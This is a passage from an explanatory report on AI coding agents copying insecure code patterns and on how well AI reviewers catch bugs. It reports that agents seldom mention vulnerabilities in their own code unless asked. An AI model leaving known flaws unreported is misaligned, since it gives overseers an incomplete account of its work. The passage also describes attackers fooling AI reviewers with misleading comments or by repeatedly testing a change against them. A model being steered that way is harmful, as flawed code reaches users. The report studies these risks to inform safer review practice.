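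The effect was much larger, probably because an agent had to study the surrounding project to fill the gap in its code, whereas it could ignore a neighbouring application. The researchers also chose places where a safety check mattered and similar code existed, so 35.4 points is not an estimate for everyday tasks. Every version of these projects contained similar code, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from bad examples doing harm and how much from good ones helping.

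Instructions changed the effect but did not remove it. Telling agents to follow the project's style, a normal request in a company, made them more likely to copy both good and bad patterns. In the C and C++ projects, gaps of 11 to 32 points remained even when agents were warned not to copy bugs or reminded about security. In the server tasks, the warning also made agents benefit less from secure examples.

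Reviewers can easily miss a flaw that an agent copied from existing code, because the new code looks like the rest of the project. This can happen if the shop's order search has always built its database queries unsafely and the agent writes the login query the same way. Once merged, the login query gives the next agent another bad example. The shop should therefore fix known flaws before it assigns related work, and a reviewer who finds a flaw in an agent's code should also check the existing code that the agent may have copied.

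When asked to look for bugs in the flawed code they had just written, three agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases on average. They rarely mentioned it without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the vulnerability in 11.8% of its final messages on flawed code, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A separate review step could therefore catch many flaws that agents would otherwise leave unreported.

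### Whether AI reviewers can make up for lost attention

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI reviewers find bugs that people had already confirmed and fixed. The researchers traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it and gave an agent that pull request without saying it contained a bug. The agent could explore the project and then listed its findings in order of severity. Three models judged whether a finding matched the known bug, and their verdicts agreed closely with the researchers' own on a sample of 40.

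On 1,000 pull requests from public projects, the best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that people discovered only after merging. The second figure is the best evidence that an AI reviewer can add something to a human one. Because it is lower than the first, it also suggests that bugs people overlook tend to be harder for a model, so human and AI reviewers do not miss bugs independently.

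In the invented example, one hurried reviewer let 15 flaws through each month. An AI reviewer that found 64% of those would reduce the number to 5.4, if the developer fixed every flaw it found. Before the workload doubled, two reviewers let 3.6 through. For ordinary mistakes, automated review could plausibly replace much of the human attention that companies have lost.

The case is weaker for security. The benchmark covers bugs in general, and the AI reviewers did worse on large pull requests and on bugs that require understanding distant parts of the code. Many vulnerabilities also require this understanding. For instance, a reviewer may have to follow a request through several files to judge whether a customer could open somebody else's order. Performance also fell by up to 25.5% on another 800 tasks from one large company's private code, where more of the bugs depended on knowledge of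 the project.

An AI review does not necessarily improve the human review. Yang, He and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. A reviewer may also take a clean AI report as a reason to approve a pull request without reading it.

The reviewing agents in the benchmark sometimes accepted a misleading description or code comment as true, even though nobody was trying to fool them. A deliberate attacker could privately revise a change and test it against the same commercial reviewer until it passed, which is much harder to do with a particular human reviewer.

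Companies therefore do better to choose in advance which changes a person must read than to let the size of the backlog determine it. Soualhi and Suleiman call for strict controls based on which files a change touches. The web shop could require a person to read changes to workflows, lock files and the login code. It could also require this for any task that began with an outsider's issue, since file rules would not catch every attack of that kind. It should also ask its agents for small changes. AI reviewers find a smaller share of the bugs in large changes, and earlier research cited by Yang, He and colleagues found that a smaller share of people's review comments on large changes is useful.
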